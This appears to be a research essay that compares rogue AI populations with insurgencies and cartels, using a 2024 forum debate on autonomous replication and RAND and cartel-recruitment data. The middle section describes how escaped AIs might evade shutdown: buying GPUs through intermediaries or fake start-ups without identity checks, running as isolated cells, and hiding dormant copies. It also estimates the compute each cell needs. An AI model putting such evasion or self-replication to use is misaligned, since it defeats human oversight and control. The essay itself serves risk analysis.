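# Insurgencies and criminal networks as a comparison for rogue AI

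## What the comparison claims

Governments have long fought organizations that hide among ordinary people, such as guerrilla armies, drug cartels and hacker gangs. Many of these organizations outlasted large efforts to destroy them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use that history to judge what would happen if AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves onto many computers and resisted removal. The comparison is appealing because researchers can count how many armed groups survived and how many people they killed, while there is no such record for a large population of runaway AI systems.

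People who accept the comparison draw different lessons from the same facts about human groups. Some infer that escaped AI would be a lasting danger because nobody could eradicate it. Others infer that it would be a nuisance that societies could live with, as they do with organized crime. The scope of either inference depends on what "rogue", "eradicate" and "contain" mean.

### Rogue AI and the groups it resembles

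A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organization. If a thief copies a model from a company's servers and runs it for a fraud business, the model is not yet rogue, because the thief controls it. It would become rogue if it moved to servers the thief did not know about and kept working there. A rogue AI population is many copies or variants of such a system running on separate machines.

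The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a different test in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He calls an AI potentially rogue if it is autonomous and could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. A comparison with crime and insurgency that used this test would assume that an uncontrolled system could do catastrophic harm, but people dispute how much harm such a system would do.

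A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the model also requires compute, meaning processors and electricity. The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

A rogue AI that could not obtain computing power for itself would not last long, so researchers look for a cluster of abilities called autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists four. The system can make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime. It can turn money or other resources into more computing power. It can install its own weights and supporting software on new machines and improve itself. It can also recognize when a strategy is failing and switch to another. An AI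 would show all of these except self-improvement if it earned fees as a freelance programmer, rented a server, started a copy of itself there, and moved to another provider when the first closed its account.

The definition of ARA leaves out the ability to escape from a developer. Kinniment and colleagues did this on purpose, because someone might steal or leak the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk. They also tested four AI agents on 12 tasks easier than ARA, from finding a password in a file system to phishing a real student who had agreed to take part. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, one of them researched a different person with the same name as the target. The researchers judged these agents far from capable of ARA, but warned that their tests could not rule it out for near-future agents. The agents ran on GPT-4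 and an early Claude model, so the results are out of date, but the definition is still useful.

An AI agent can replicate without copying model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes an agent that copies only small text files, such as its history and to-do list, which together are probably no more than a millionth the size of a weights file. If a commercial provider hosts the model behind such an agent, the provider can cut the agent off, a weakness that an AI with its own weights does not have.

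An insurgency is an organized armed campaign by a non-state group against a government. The FARC guerrillas waged one against the Colombian state from the 1960s until a peace agreement in 2016. A criminal network is a set of people who cooperate in continuing illegal business, with or without a formal hierarchy. The Sinaloa Cartel in Mexico is an example, and so is a loose circle of hackers in which one writes malicious software, others use it to break into companies, and another launders the ransom.

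Eradication means removing every part of a group that could regrow. Police who jail forty members of a smuggling ring but miss the two who know the suppliers have not eradicated it. A rogue AI could restart from one forgotten copy of its weights on a disconnected drive. Containment means keeping a surviving group below a stated level of size or harm, as when an army cannot destroy a guerrilla force but confines it to a border region and holds its killings to a few dozen a year. Without a stated level, any group that has not yet won would count as contained. AI researchers also use "containment" in a different sense, to mean locking an AI inside a test environment.

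### The exchange of 2024

A short and unusually careful statement of the comparison comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. On May 31, 2024, in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who worked at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety center, argued that people who worry about AI were neglecting this danger. He started from the point that if a GPU costs a dollar an hour and an AI can reliably earn more than that with it, the AI can pay for copies of itself, and the copies can pay for more.

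Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, but he did not think anyone could bring it back to zero. People would already be sharing the original model over file-sharing networks. Shutting down the internet would starve cities because the world's logistics depend on it. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough either, since individuals could launch the model again or the AI could lie dormant on local computers. If an AI could fully adapt, hide and resist shutdown, he put a 60 percent probability on an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. He thought early versions with weaker abilities would probably be "very dumb" and that people might stop them.

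Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has since left OpenAI, took the opposite view. In the comments collected as *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that ARA was "just not a very compelling threat model". He argued that AIs operating this way would be at the fringes of human society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. They would have to keep pace with AI companies on far less compute, and once they spent large sums they would also have to fool law enforcement. He made an exception for superintelligences, which he thought could manage all of this. In his account, ARA began as a benchmark that was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, and people came to mistake it for a danger in its own right. The 2023 paper by Kinniment and colleagues partly supports his account, since it presents ARA as a threshold for bounding risk, but it also describes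 the harm that many copies could do.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt partly agreed with Ngo but doubted that rogue AIs would be so easy to cut off. Ngo answered that the crimes an AI might commit for money would be hard to stop, but its payments for compute would be relatively easy to block. Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of the 2023 paper, joined the discussion in response. He does threat modeling and risk assessment at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

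In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, Wijk supposed that the AIs already had money and considered what other obstacles they would face. They would need to buy or rent GPUs. He noted that large numbers of untracked GPUs were scattered around the world, and that he could rent or buy them himself with minimal identity checks. An AI could recruit people to buy them in shops, take anonymous deliveries through intermediaries, or have someone set up a fake AI start-up. If the United States and its allies tightened controls, other countries might keep laxer rules. Wijk thought the AIs could house the machines with data-center operators who ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings, since each installation would draw fairly little power.

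The remaining obstacle was law enforcement. Wijk imagined the AIs working as dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each with enough labor to devise its own security, so that whatever exposed one cell would not expose the rest. Insurgent groups and hacker networks, he wrote, have seemed "very difficult to fully eliminate", even when their opponents spent heavily, so roughly human-level AIs organized the same way might be hard to eliminate too.

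That argument contains one sentence of historical evidence, in which Wijk says only that such groups "seem" hard to eliminate. He names no group and cites no study. Most of his comment is about the market for GPUs, and whether those parts are right depends on facts about chips and sellers, not on what happened in Colombia or Afghanistan.

The participants did try to estimate how big a cell would be. Greenblatt guessed that the weights of a capable model might take up 5 terabytes even when compressed. That is too much for the memory of one server with eight H100s, a common data-center GPU, but might fit across eight to twelve such servers. Wijk then checked whether servers joined by an ordinary link of 1 gigabyte per second could share the work. He assumed a 10-terabyte model spread over 20 servers, with 32 kilobytes passing from one server to the next for each token (a word or part of a word).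 The link could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second, which he halved to be realistic. At that rate, each server would perform about 3.75 quadrillion operations a second, or 20 to 25 percent of its capacity. He called this borderline but probably workable.

On those guesses, a working cell needs between 64 and 160 data-center chips, though a smaller model of equal ability would need fewer. Chips in such numbers were obtainable. One participant said they had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without any identity check. A dormant copy needs only a few terabytes of storage, which fit on hard drives that anyone can buy. Removing everything from which the population could regrow is therefore a separate job from shutting down the running copies, and a much harder one.

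Wijk claimed only that, in a world like that of 2024, people might find it difficult to shut down human-level rogue AIs completely, even with a concerted effort. He did not expect rogue AIs to obtain even 5 percent of the world's GPUs. He thought the world could deny them most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. He also did not think the skills needed to survive would be enough for a takeover or significant damage. Those would probably require much greater abilities, many more resources, or AIs already at work in key parts of the military. A massive disaster caused by self-replicating, "somewhat dumb" agents was not one of his main worries.

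Wijk had suggested that an AI too unskilled to evade shutdown could not be much of a threat. Another commenter pointed out that such an AI might still do serious harm from inside the company that built it, using whatever access its developers had given it. Wijk agreed that his claim was too broad and said he had meant only AIs operating independently.

A separate comparison with organized crime concerns an AI that is still inside a company. Some people ask how software "trapped inside a computer" could hurt anyone, and Said (2023), in *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, responds with examples of crime bosses who kept working from prison. Lucky Luciano controlled New York Harbor from his cell. Vincent Basciano ordered killings from behind bars. Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, ran the Sinaloa Cartel through surrogates and bribed nearly everyone in his Mexican prison before he escaped.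 Said adds that the AI systems of 2023 were less restricted than Guzmán was, since anyone on the internet could talk to them, they had been trained on most of the internet, and some developers let the public download the weights.

These cases show that a confined mind can act through other people. But each of the bosses had built a loyal organization before his arrest, and an AI would have to win its helpers from scratch. Said also notes that a maximum-security prison in Colorado now holds Guzmán, which suggests that the better confinement Said asks for can work. These cases concern whether an AI gets out, whereas Wijk's comparison is about what happens afterwards.

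### Two lessons from one record

Segerie drew the pessimistic lesson from how hard eradication is. If an AI could hide on laptops and work with some humans, he told Ngo, "We have to live with this endemic virus." Any copies that survived would spread again, so the only cure he could see was some sort of "pivotal act", a single drastic intervention that would remove every copy, and he disliked that idea.

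The virus comparison is milder than it sounds, because epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it persists in a population at a fairly steady level, and societies carry several such diseases without falling apart. Segerie seems to accept this for the near term. He compared the outcome to being stuck forever with ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose creator gave it the goal of destroying humanity and which failed. That would be "not existential, but pretty annoying", he wrote, though he added that people would die. His deeper fear is that the surviving AIs would improve, as selection favored the copies best at lasting. He said he did not know whether this would happen fast, slowly or up to some ceiling. The pessimistic lesson therefore holds only if the AIs that survive come back stronger than before.

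Nora Belrose drew the optimistic lesson some months before the exchange, in a comment on the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's post *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). She wrote that good humans have kept bad ones "more-or-less under control for millennia", and took this as strong evidence that good AIs could do the same to rogue AIs. She found the evidence mixed on whether AI would favor attackers or defenders in general, but leaned weakly toward defenders, mainly because she expected power to centralize.

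The defenders in Belrose's argument are AIs, so her claim differs from the simpler one that police and armies would cope. Replies to her comment criticized her choice of historical examples. One commenter cited the conquistadors, who overthrew civilizations he considered roughly equal to their own. Another cited the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans, and asked whether societies had controlled bad actors well enough.

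These objections have force, but they shift the comparison from insurgency and crime to conquest. The state remains stronger than ordinary insurgents or criminals for most of the struggle, which is not true in a conquest. Which history applies depends on how capable the rogue AIs are compared with whoever is hunting them. Wijk limited his claim to AIs of roughly human level, and Ngo excluded superintelligences from his optimism. The history of guerrillas and cartels probably gives little reason for either optimism or pessimism about an AI far beyond human ability.

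### The optimistic argument, step by step

Neither Belrose nor Ngo wrote the optimistic argument out in full. It needs three premises:

1. Insurgencies and criminal networks survive sustained attempts to suppress them.
2. The harm that the survivors do stays bounded, and societies go on functioning around them.
3. Whatever keeps that harm bounded would also act on a rogue AI population.

If all three hold, a rogue AI population might prove impossible to eradicate and still do only limited harm.

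The survival of human groups helps the optimist's case, even though a record of easy eradication would be happier news. If states usually destroyed such groups, destruction alone might explain why the groups did so little damage, and we could learn nothing from the record about living with an enemy that nobody can destroy.

Measuring how often groups survive requires a list of all the groups that states tried to suppress, with when and how each one ended. Pessimists need this evidence at least as much as optimists do. The list has to include obscure groups that collapsed within a year, because groups often become famous by lasting, and a sample of famous groups will make survival look normal. Police operations against hackers' servers provide fewer cases, but they are closer to rogue AI.

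Testing whether harm stays bounded requires figures for deaths and losses over the whole life of each group. The worst cases matter more than the average, because harm of this sort may have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. A study of surviving groups that looked only at insurgencies still in progress would miss the ones that won, and would find bounded harm partly because of how it chose its cases. The Taliban, for example, fought the Afghan government and its allies for about twenty years, then stopped being an insurgency and became the government when they took Kabul in August 2021.

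Finding out whether the limits on human groups would also apply to AI requires identifying what causes those limits and checking whether each cause would also affect an AI. Counting human groups cannot show this. A guerrilla commander has to find, feed and trust recruits, but a rogue AI can copy itself, so a shortage of recruits would mostly stop being a limit, while a shortage of money might remain one. The relevant evidence includes tests of what AI models can do, the prices and rules of the market for compute, and the record of crimes that software already carries out with little human help.

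Greenblatt and Ngo disagreed on this point. Greenblatt expected rogue AIs to have more skilled labor than any human organization has ever had. Ngo replied that the more labor they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. Greenblatt had already conceded that AI companies would also have vast amounts of such labor, and that he did not know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

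## How armed groups end, and how many survive

Several research teams have listed armed groups and recorded how each one ended. Their lists help test Wijk's impression that insurgents and hacker networks are very difficult to eliminate, which is also the first premise of the optimistic argument. The lists cover terrorist and insurgent groups far better than criminal ones.

### What became of 648 terrorist groups

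The biggest of these lists comes from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US military. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) examined 648 terrorist groups that existed at some time between 1968 and 2006. They counted as a terrorist group any non-state organization with at least a loose central command that used political violence against noncombatants to spread fear. The groups ranged from a few French anti-war activists to armies of more than 10,000, and nearly two-thirds had fewer than 100 members.

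A group's first year is the year of the first sign that it existed and meant to use violence, and its last is the year of the earliest evidence that it had ceased to exist or had given up terrorism. Jones and Libicki judged the main cause of each ending, even where several causes had contributed. "Policing" means that police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members, and "military force" means that soldiers did. "Politics" covers groups that turned to nonviolent methods, with or without a formal peace agreement. "Victory" means that the group's goals came about, whether or not the group helped achieve them. The Armenian Resistance Group, for example, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, though the group had played no part in the collapse.

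Under this coding, 268 groups ended and most of their members stopped engaging in terrorism. Of the other 380, 244 were still active in 2006 and 136 had splintered, meaning that their members joined another group or founded a new one. Jones and Libicki left the splintered groups out of their percentages because the terrorism had continued.

| What happened to the group | Number | Share of the 268 full endings | Share of the 404 groups that ended in any way | Share of all 648 |
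|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43% | 28% | 18% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 26% | 17% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Splintered | 136 | – | 34% | 21% |
| Still active in 2006 | 244 | – | – | 38% |

Police broke up 40 percent of the 268 groups, or about 107, which is only 17 percent of all 648. Jones and Libicki give the 40 percent in their abstract without the 268, so someone who read only the abstract might conclude that police can expect to break up two in five terrorist groups.

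Both figures are correct. The 40 percent is a share of only the groups that ended, which suited Jones and Libicki, who were advising the US government on which tools to use against al-Qaeda. Estimating whether a hidden, hostile group will survive a campaign against it requires a denominator that includes the survivors. It probably also makes sense to exclude the groups that won or turned to politics, since nobody hunted those down. That leaves 507 groups, of which police and soldiers ended 127, or a quarter.

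That quarter is a count at one date, and it understates how many groups states will eventually destroy. Some of the 244 groups still active in 2006 had started only a few years earlier and had hardly had time to fail. Jones and Libicki's book opens with "All terrorist groups eventually end," but for those 244 groups that was a prediction. The same problem affected their comparison of religious groups with the rest. Only 32 percent of religious groups had ended, against 62 percent of all groups, but the religious groups were newer, with a median start year of 1997 against 1988 for the others. When Jones and Libicki compared groups that had started in the same period, religious groups still lasted longer. They did not correct the overall percentages in this way. The removal rate, meaning the share of active groups that states destroy each year, would be a fairer measure of how hard it is to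 destroy them.

A group can also count as ended in this data when it is far from eradicated. Police came close to eradicating the United Freedom Front, which claimed about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, by arresting all seven of its known members in 1984 and 1985. The book also gives the Black Liberation Army as an example of successful policing. By 1974, 18 of its members were in prison, but the survivors still carried out a handful of attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is recorded as ended by policing, although the cult still exists under another name.

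A group's size strongly affected how it ended. Policing worked fairly well against groups of fewer than 1,000 members and almost never against bigger ones. Groups that grew past 10,000 won more than a quarter of the time. When a group was strong enough to fight an insurgency, military force ended it in 25 percent of cases, against 7 percent for terrorist groups in general. In Jones and Libicki's statistical model, peak size alone explained 32 percent of the variance in how long groups lasted, and adding ideology, goals, national income and type of government raised that only to 34 percent. They warn that the cause may run the other way, because a group that lasts has more time to recruit. An AI that could copy itself would not need years to become numerous, so if size does protect a group, a rogue AI population might get that protection early. But 10,000 copies of a program might lack the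 sympathetic public that usually surrounds a human group of that size.

### How insurgencies ended

Insurgencies are larger and deadlier than the typical group on the terrorism list, and insurgents have won far more often than those groups have. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) covers 89 insurgencies since the Second World War. RAND analysts, most of whom already knew the region or the war, judged who had won. Governments won 28 and insurgents 26. In another 19 neither side got all it wanted, and 16 were still going on. Governments won 52 percent of the wars that had a winner, 38 percent of the wars that were over, and 31 percent of all 89.

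Those verdicts involved some fine judgments. Connable and Libicki generally called the outcome mixed if a government survived but made concessions. They counted a government as the winner if it destroyed the insurgents' fighters, their political structure, or both, but they acknowledge that some crushed movements reappeared years or decades later. The 26 insurgent victories are a different problem for the optimist, because those groups survived and then whatever had contained them stopped working.

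The median insurgency lasted ten years, according to Connable and Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010). When a war turned clearly in one side's favor at or just before that point, the fighting typically didn't fade out until around year 16. The longer a war went on, the more likely the government was to win, though the relationship was weak. Outside help mattered more. Insurgents backed by a foreign government won about two-thirds of the decided cases, compared with about one in five for those whose sponsor had withdrawn completely. Connable and Libicki call this one of their most robust results, but caution that all their findings are correlations. Even weak insurgencies won half of their decided cases, according to RAND's announcement of the study, which mentions weak or inept governments among the reasons.

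A later RAND study, *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013), looked for what successful governments had in common by comparing the 71 insurgencies that, by its count, began and ended between the Second World War and 2010. The main analysis leaves out 12 of these, one because its outcome was unclear and 11 because the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the result more than the fighting had. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59 and lost 31, with mixed outcomes counted as wins for whichever side had done better. Across all 71, governments won 29, so leaving out the 12 raises their success rate from 41 to 47 percent.

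The smaller sample is probably the better guide for rogue AI, because no government could withdraw from the computers its own country depends on the way France withdrew from Algeria.

The median war lasted just under ten years, with a median of about 11 years for wars that governments won and 8 for those they lost. Paul and colleagues also divided each war into phases and recorded who was ahead at the end of each. In the wars that governments went on to win, the insurgents were ahead in 32 of the 58 earlier phases. Someone looking at those wars halfway through might well have thought the insurgents were impossible to beat.

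All 28 winning governments met three conditions, and no losing government met all three. The winners cut the insurgents' supply of recruits, weapons, money, information and shelter. They and their forces were committed to winning, while some losing governments cared more about their own wealth or about keeping foreign aid. The winners' forces also adapted when the insurgents changed tactics. Of the 33 governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment, 23 lost.

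Supplies also mattered more than popularity. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which the insurgents kept their popular support but lost much of their supply. They lost all three in which most people backed the government but the insurgents' supplies kept coming. This is the finding that applies most readily to AI, because a rogue AI population might need no popular support but would need computing power and a way to pay for it. Ngo expected that blocking those payments would stop it.

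The study's statistics look stronger than they are. Paul and colleagues drew up a scorecard of 15 good and 11 bad government practices, and it separated every win from every loss in the 59 cases. That perfect result is a little suspicious because they took some of their factors from the case histories and then tested them on the same cases. It is easier to see that an army "adapted" once you know that it won. Cutting off an enemy's recruits and weapons is also a large part of what it means to defeat him, so the conditions may describe victory about as much as they explain it. A test on wars not used to build the scorecard would be more convincing.

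The two insurgency studies do not confirm each other either, at least on the win rate. Paul and colleagues chose their cases from a list that Libicki supplied, so the samples overlap heavily.

Three long wars that were still going on in 2006, when analysts collected the data for Connable and Libicki's 2010 study, have since ended. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 (a government win in the study's categories), the FARC made peace in 2016 (a mixed outcome), and the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 (an insurgent win). Three cases are too few to change the averages much, but they are consistent with the earlier pattern. The Sri Lankan case also shows that a state can sometimes destroy even a large and capable insurgency, though it took more than thirty years.

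Some endings do not last. Connable and Libicki write that "defeated" insurgencies can break up into smaller, more violent terrorist groups, or go quiet and wait. Members of the Provisional IRA who opposed its ceasefire broke away in late 1997 to form the Real Irish Republican Army, and Peru's Shining Path guerrillas re-emerged after the state had apparently beaten them. Jones and Libicki say they chose groups that had ended for the three detailed case studies in their book, but one of those groups, al-Qaeda in Iraq, rebuilt itself, became the Islamic State, and captured the city of Mosul in June 2014.

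In a brief analysis, Paul and colleagues found that peace after a government victory held longer where the government had carried out significant reforms during the war and had made its army more professional or more respectful of human rights. Presumably such reforms leave people with less reason to take up arms again. It is hard to see what would similarly keep a leftover copy of an AI from running again, since it would need no grievance, only a machine and someone or something to launch it.

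### Groups that never make the list

These survival figures all depend on which groups the researchers knew about. RAND's 2010 insurgency study started from a list of civil wars by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin. According to the blog Fabius Maximus (2010), which quotes their rules, a conflict had to kill at least 1,000 people in total, average at least 100 deaths a year, and kill at least 100 people on each side. These rules exclude a revolt that an army crushed in two weeks with 200 dead. RAND then dropped 51 conflicts that were coups or spontaneous uprisings, according to the blog.

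Fearon and Laitin put the median length of their civil wars at roughly six years, while the median for RAND's 89 insurgencies is ten. Part of the gap comes from the extra years that unfinished wars had accumulated by 2006, but much of it may come from RAND's exclusion of short conflicts. RAND had a reason to exclude them, since a coup that is over in a day teaches little about fighting guerrillas. But anyone who uses the ten-year figure to argue that hidden groups are durable is relying on a list that leaves out many short-lived groups.

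The terrorism list also has gaps. Jones and Libicki built it from a database of reported incidents, which tracked only international terrorism until 1998, so a small domestic group that formed and ended in the 1970s could easily be missing. A cell that police broke up before its first attack would probably be missing too. Nearly 40 percent of the small groups on the list operated in high-income countries. Jones and Libicki suggest this may be partly because the news media there are more likely to report on them.

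Adding the missing groups would almost certainly make states look more successful. The same selection bias would probably affect records of rogue AI. If a hosting company closes an odd-looking account after three days, nobody may find out that an AI was paying for it, so the first rogue AI that researchers study in detail is likely to be one that lasted.

Splinter groups distort the count in the opposite direction. If they count as endings, 404 of the 648 terrorist groups ended, or 62 percent, and terrorist groups look fragile. But in 136 of those cases the members went on with the violence. That is 34 percent of the 404. (A note in the book prints 28 percent, which does not match its own counts.)

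Leaving the splintered groups out of the percentages only partly solves the problem. Suppose a group breaks up, its members start a new one, and police destroy the new one two years later. If both names made the news, the list contains one splintering and one police success, though the same people were involved in both. The published totals do not show how often this happened, so some of the 136 splintered groups may have ended for good a little later under another name. Following members from one group to the next would be better than counting names, but much harder.

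Connable and Libicki write that most insurgencies fail, because even a weak state is usually stronger and better organized than its opponents, but in their own sample governments won 28 and lost 26. They also cite an estimate that every Latin American uprising that followed the Cuban model failed, so completely that "not even their names survived". Uprisings like these mostly killed too few people to be included in a list of wars. When people argue from general knowledge, they think instead of the Taliban, the FARC and the IRA, which are famous largely because they lasted. An impression like Wijk's, formed from reading history and the news, is therefore likely to overstate how hard the average group is to eliminate.

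How much it overstates the difficulty is unclear. The missing groups were mostly small, new or incompetent, while Wijk was concerned with AIs skilled enough to run dozens of separate, well-hidden cells. The insurgencies that lasted long enough to be counted might be a fairer comparison for AIs that capable, but the missing groups are a closer match if the first rogue AIs are as clumsy as Segerie expected.

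### The group, its cause and its market

A state can destroy a group without removing the conditions that made it possible. The Medellín cartel dominated the cocaine trade in the 1980s. Colombian police killed its leader, Pablo Escobar, in December 1993, and the cartel soon collapsed. Its rivals in the city of Cali took over much of the business. After police arrested the main Cali leaders in 1995, smaller Colombian gangs, guerrillas, paramilitaries and Mexican traffickers divided up Cali's share of the trade. A count of defeated groups would include both cartels as police successes, but Colombia is still the world's largest producer of cocaine.

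The market survived because people in the United States and Europe kept paying for cocaine, farmers kept growing coca, and anyone who could connect the two stood to make a fortune. A political group's cause can outlive it in much the same way. The Provisional IRA stopped fighting, but people still wanted a united Ireland, and a few were still ready to kill for it. Political and criminal motives also mix. *Resolving Insurgencies*, a monograph on 12 insurgencies, puts those that degenerated into plain terrorism or crime in a separate category. In those cases, the government has defeated the political threat but may still have to deal with the kidnappings and the drug money.

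The survival of an armed group can mean that its organization, its cause or its trade continues. The RAND figures cover only organizations. Causes and markets have probably lasted much longer, though nobody has counted them in the same way, and it is hard to say when a cause has ended.

For a rogue AI, a single running copy is roughly like one member of a group, or like a cell if it needs a dozen servers to run. Shutting it down is like making an arrest, though it may weaken the population even less than an arrest weakens a gang, because the other copies have the same abilities. A report that companies had shut down 5,000 rogue copies would show their effort, but readers could tell little about the result unless the report also gave the number still running and the number started since.

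All the copies of one model are more like a group. Investigators could in principle eliminate them by finding every copy, as police ended the United Freedom Front by finding every member. But Jones and Libicki treated a group as ended once it stopped using terrorism. By that test, an AI model would have ended when its last running copy shut down, even if its weights remained on a forgotten drive. Eradication would also require destroying the stored copies. Variants raise the splintering problem again. If some copies retrained themselves until the tools for detecting the original no longer recognized them, a government could correctly announce that the original was extinct while its descendants were still running.

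The rogue population might include descendants of several models that escaped separately. How long it lasted would depend partly on how well each lineage hid and partly on how often new models escaped. Downloadable weights, computing power rented out with few questions asked, and easy ways to make money online would make new escapes more likely, much as demand for cocaine brought in new traffickers. A government that removed every copy might face a new rogue population within months. Segerie raised this possibility when he said that individuals could simply launch the model again.

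The right precedent depends a good deal on who has the weights. If a model escaped from one company and nobody else held a copy, the rogue copies would be like an armed group that no one would replace, and the record of states against individual groups would be the right guide. If the weights were already on file-sharing networks, destroying every rogue copy would be more like dismantling the Medellín cartel, after which other traffickers continued the cocaine trade. The later history of that trade would then be a better guide than the fate of the cartel.

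## How groups replace their losses

When the Medellín cartel fell, other traffickers took over its business. Similarly, any group that lasts replaces the members whom police arrest or rivals kill. Its survival therefore depends on how fast it recruits members as well as how fast its opponents remove them. An army that kills or captures 500 guerrillas a year will shrink a force that recruits 300 a year but not one that recruits 700, so the number of losses alone doesn't show whether the army is winning.

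Governments publish arrests, but hidden groups do not publish recruitment figures, so researchers seldom know both numbers for the same group.

### Mexico's cartels

Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) made the most ambitious attempt to estimate both, in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*. They wanted to explain how the cartels could lose thousands of members every year and still grow more violent. They had no membership lists, so they worked backwards from the losses, using ten years of official figures on homicides, missing people and imprisonments, along with a list of 150 cartels active in 2020. A Mexican government research body had compiled the list, including the cartels' alliances and feuds, from newspapers and blogs about the drug trade.

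Most people who die violently or go to prison in Mexico do not belong to a cartel, so the researchers assumed that members made up only 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of the people imprisoned. Those shares imply that about 50,000 members were killed and 55,000 imprisoned over the decade.

They then wrote an equation for the size of each cartel:

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θΣCᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

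The left side is the rate at which cartel i grows, Cᵢ is its membership, and C is the total membership of all the cartels. The first term on the right, ρCᵢ, is recruitment, which rises in proportion to the cartel's size. The second term is the cartel's share of the roughly η = 110 cartel members the state arrests each week. The third term is killings by rivals. These depend on the sizes of both cartels and on Sᵢⱼ, which is larger when the two fight in more states and smaller when the victim has more allies. The last term is members who leave as a cartel gets too big to hold together. The researchers chose the rates and starting size that best reproduced the weekly deaths and arrests.

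In the best-fitting model, the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022, with a range of 160,000 to 185,000 for 2022. In 2021, they recruited about 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to killings and 5,700 to prison. They were losing roughly 7 percent of their membership a year and recruiting the equivalent of 11 percent.

The study is best known for the claim that the cartels must recruit at least 350 people a week to avoid collapse (370 elsewhere in the paper), but its own figures do not fit that claim well. Killings and arrests removed about 235 members a week in 2021, so about 235 recruits a week would have kept membership level. The figure of 350 to 370 looks more like the number the cartels actually recruited, which is why they grew.

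Prieto-Curiel and colleagues also ran the model forward to 2027 to compare policies. The changes below are relative to 2022.

| Scenario | Weekly cartel-related deaths by 2027 | Cartel members by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +40% | +26% |
| The state doubles imprisonments | +8% | +6% |
| Recruitment falls by half | −25% | −11% |

Doubling imprisonments would cut deaths in 2027 by about 23 percent and cartel membership by about 16 percent, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The study concluded that more arrests lead to more killings and more cartel members, but that is true only in comparison with 2022. Halving recruitment works better, but it is also a bigger change, because it keeps nearly 10,000 people a year out of the cartels, while doubling imprisonments removes fewer than 6,000 more. The comparison doesn't show which policy costs less per person.

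Even with no recruits, the simulated violence took three years to fall back to its 2012 level. A group with 175,000 members can keep operating for some time without replacing the members it loses.

### How far to trust the estimates

In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) welcomed the study as the first systematic estimate of cartel membership but doubted the total. The total rests on the assumed shares of 10 and 5 percent, which they called weakly justified. If the true shares were twice as high, the cartels could all be twice as large and the model would fit just as well.

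The mathematician Rojas (2023) raised a related objection in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, arguing that deaths and arrests might show how many people joined but not how many were already members. A recruitment rate of 1 percent in a group of 100,000 brings in as many people as a rate of 2 percent in a group of 50,000. He also counted 22,350 separate values for the conflicts between pairs of cartels, all produced by a formula he considered arbitrary. Finally, he asked why the study had not tested both policies together, since fewer recruits and more arrests would clearly work better than either alone.

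Prieto-Curiel accepts that nobody will ever have the data to check the membership estimate directly. In *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, a 2026 podcast interview with Zissis, he defended the figure of 350 recruits a week by arguing that with fewer recruits the cartels would already have collapsed, and with more there would be more violence than Mexico has seen. This argument supports the recruitment figure, provided the assumed shares are about right, but it does not answer Rojas's point about total membership.

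So I would not put much weight on the 175,000 figure, but the qualitative result still holds. The cartels suffered heavy losses for a decade and kept fighting, so they must have been replacing a large part of their losses.

The commentary's other objection matters more for policy. The model assumes a fixed recruitment rate, but Caulkins and colleagues pointed out that cartel leaders decide how hard to recruit and how much to pay. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in US retail drug prices would bring in about $1.5 billion a year, or more than $8,500 for each of 175,000 members, which is almost Mexico's economic output per person. They knew of no very profitable drug market that had gone unserved for lack of ordinary workers. But a shortage of capable chemists did limit the supply of LSD around 2000, after several big producers had shut down.

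Payroll records reportedly found in a February 2026 raid fit this account. They belonged to Nemesio Oseguera, the leader of the Jalisco cartel, whom soldiers killed in the raid. According to Zissis, lookouts earned as little as $140 a week and gunmen about $225, while the minimum wage was about $90. A cartel that already pays more than the minimum wage could presumably raise its offer if recruits became scarce.

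*Reducing Cartel Violence* (2025), a later modeling study, examined how to divide a budget between security and social programs. It found the existing split nearly optimal but the total too small to reduce violence much. That result is in tension with the claim that cutting recruitment is the only way to reduce violence.

### A simple model

The basic contest needs only one equation. The following version is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

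dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K) − rN

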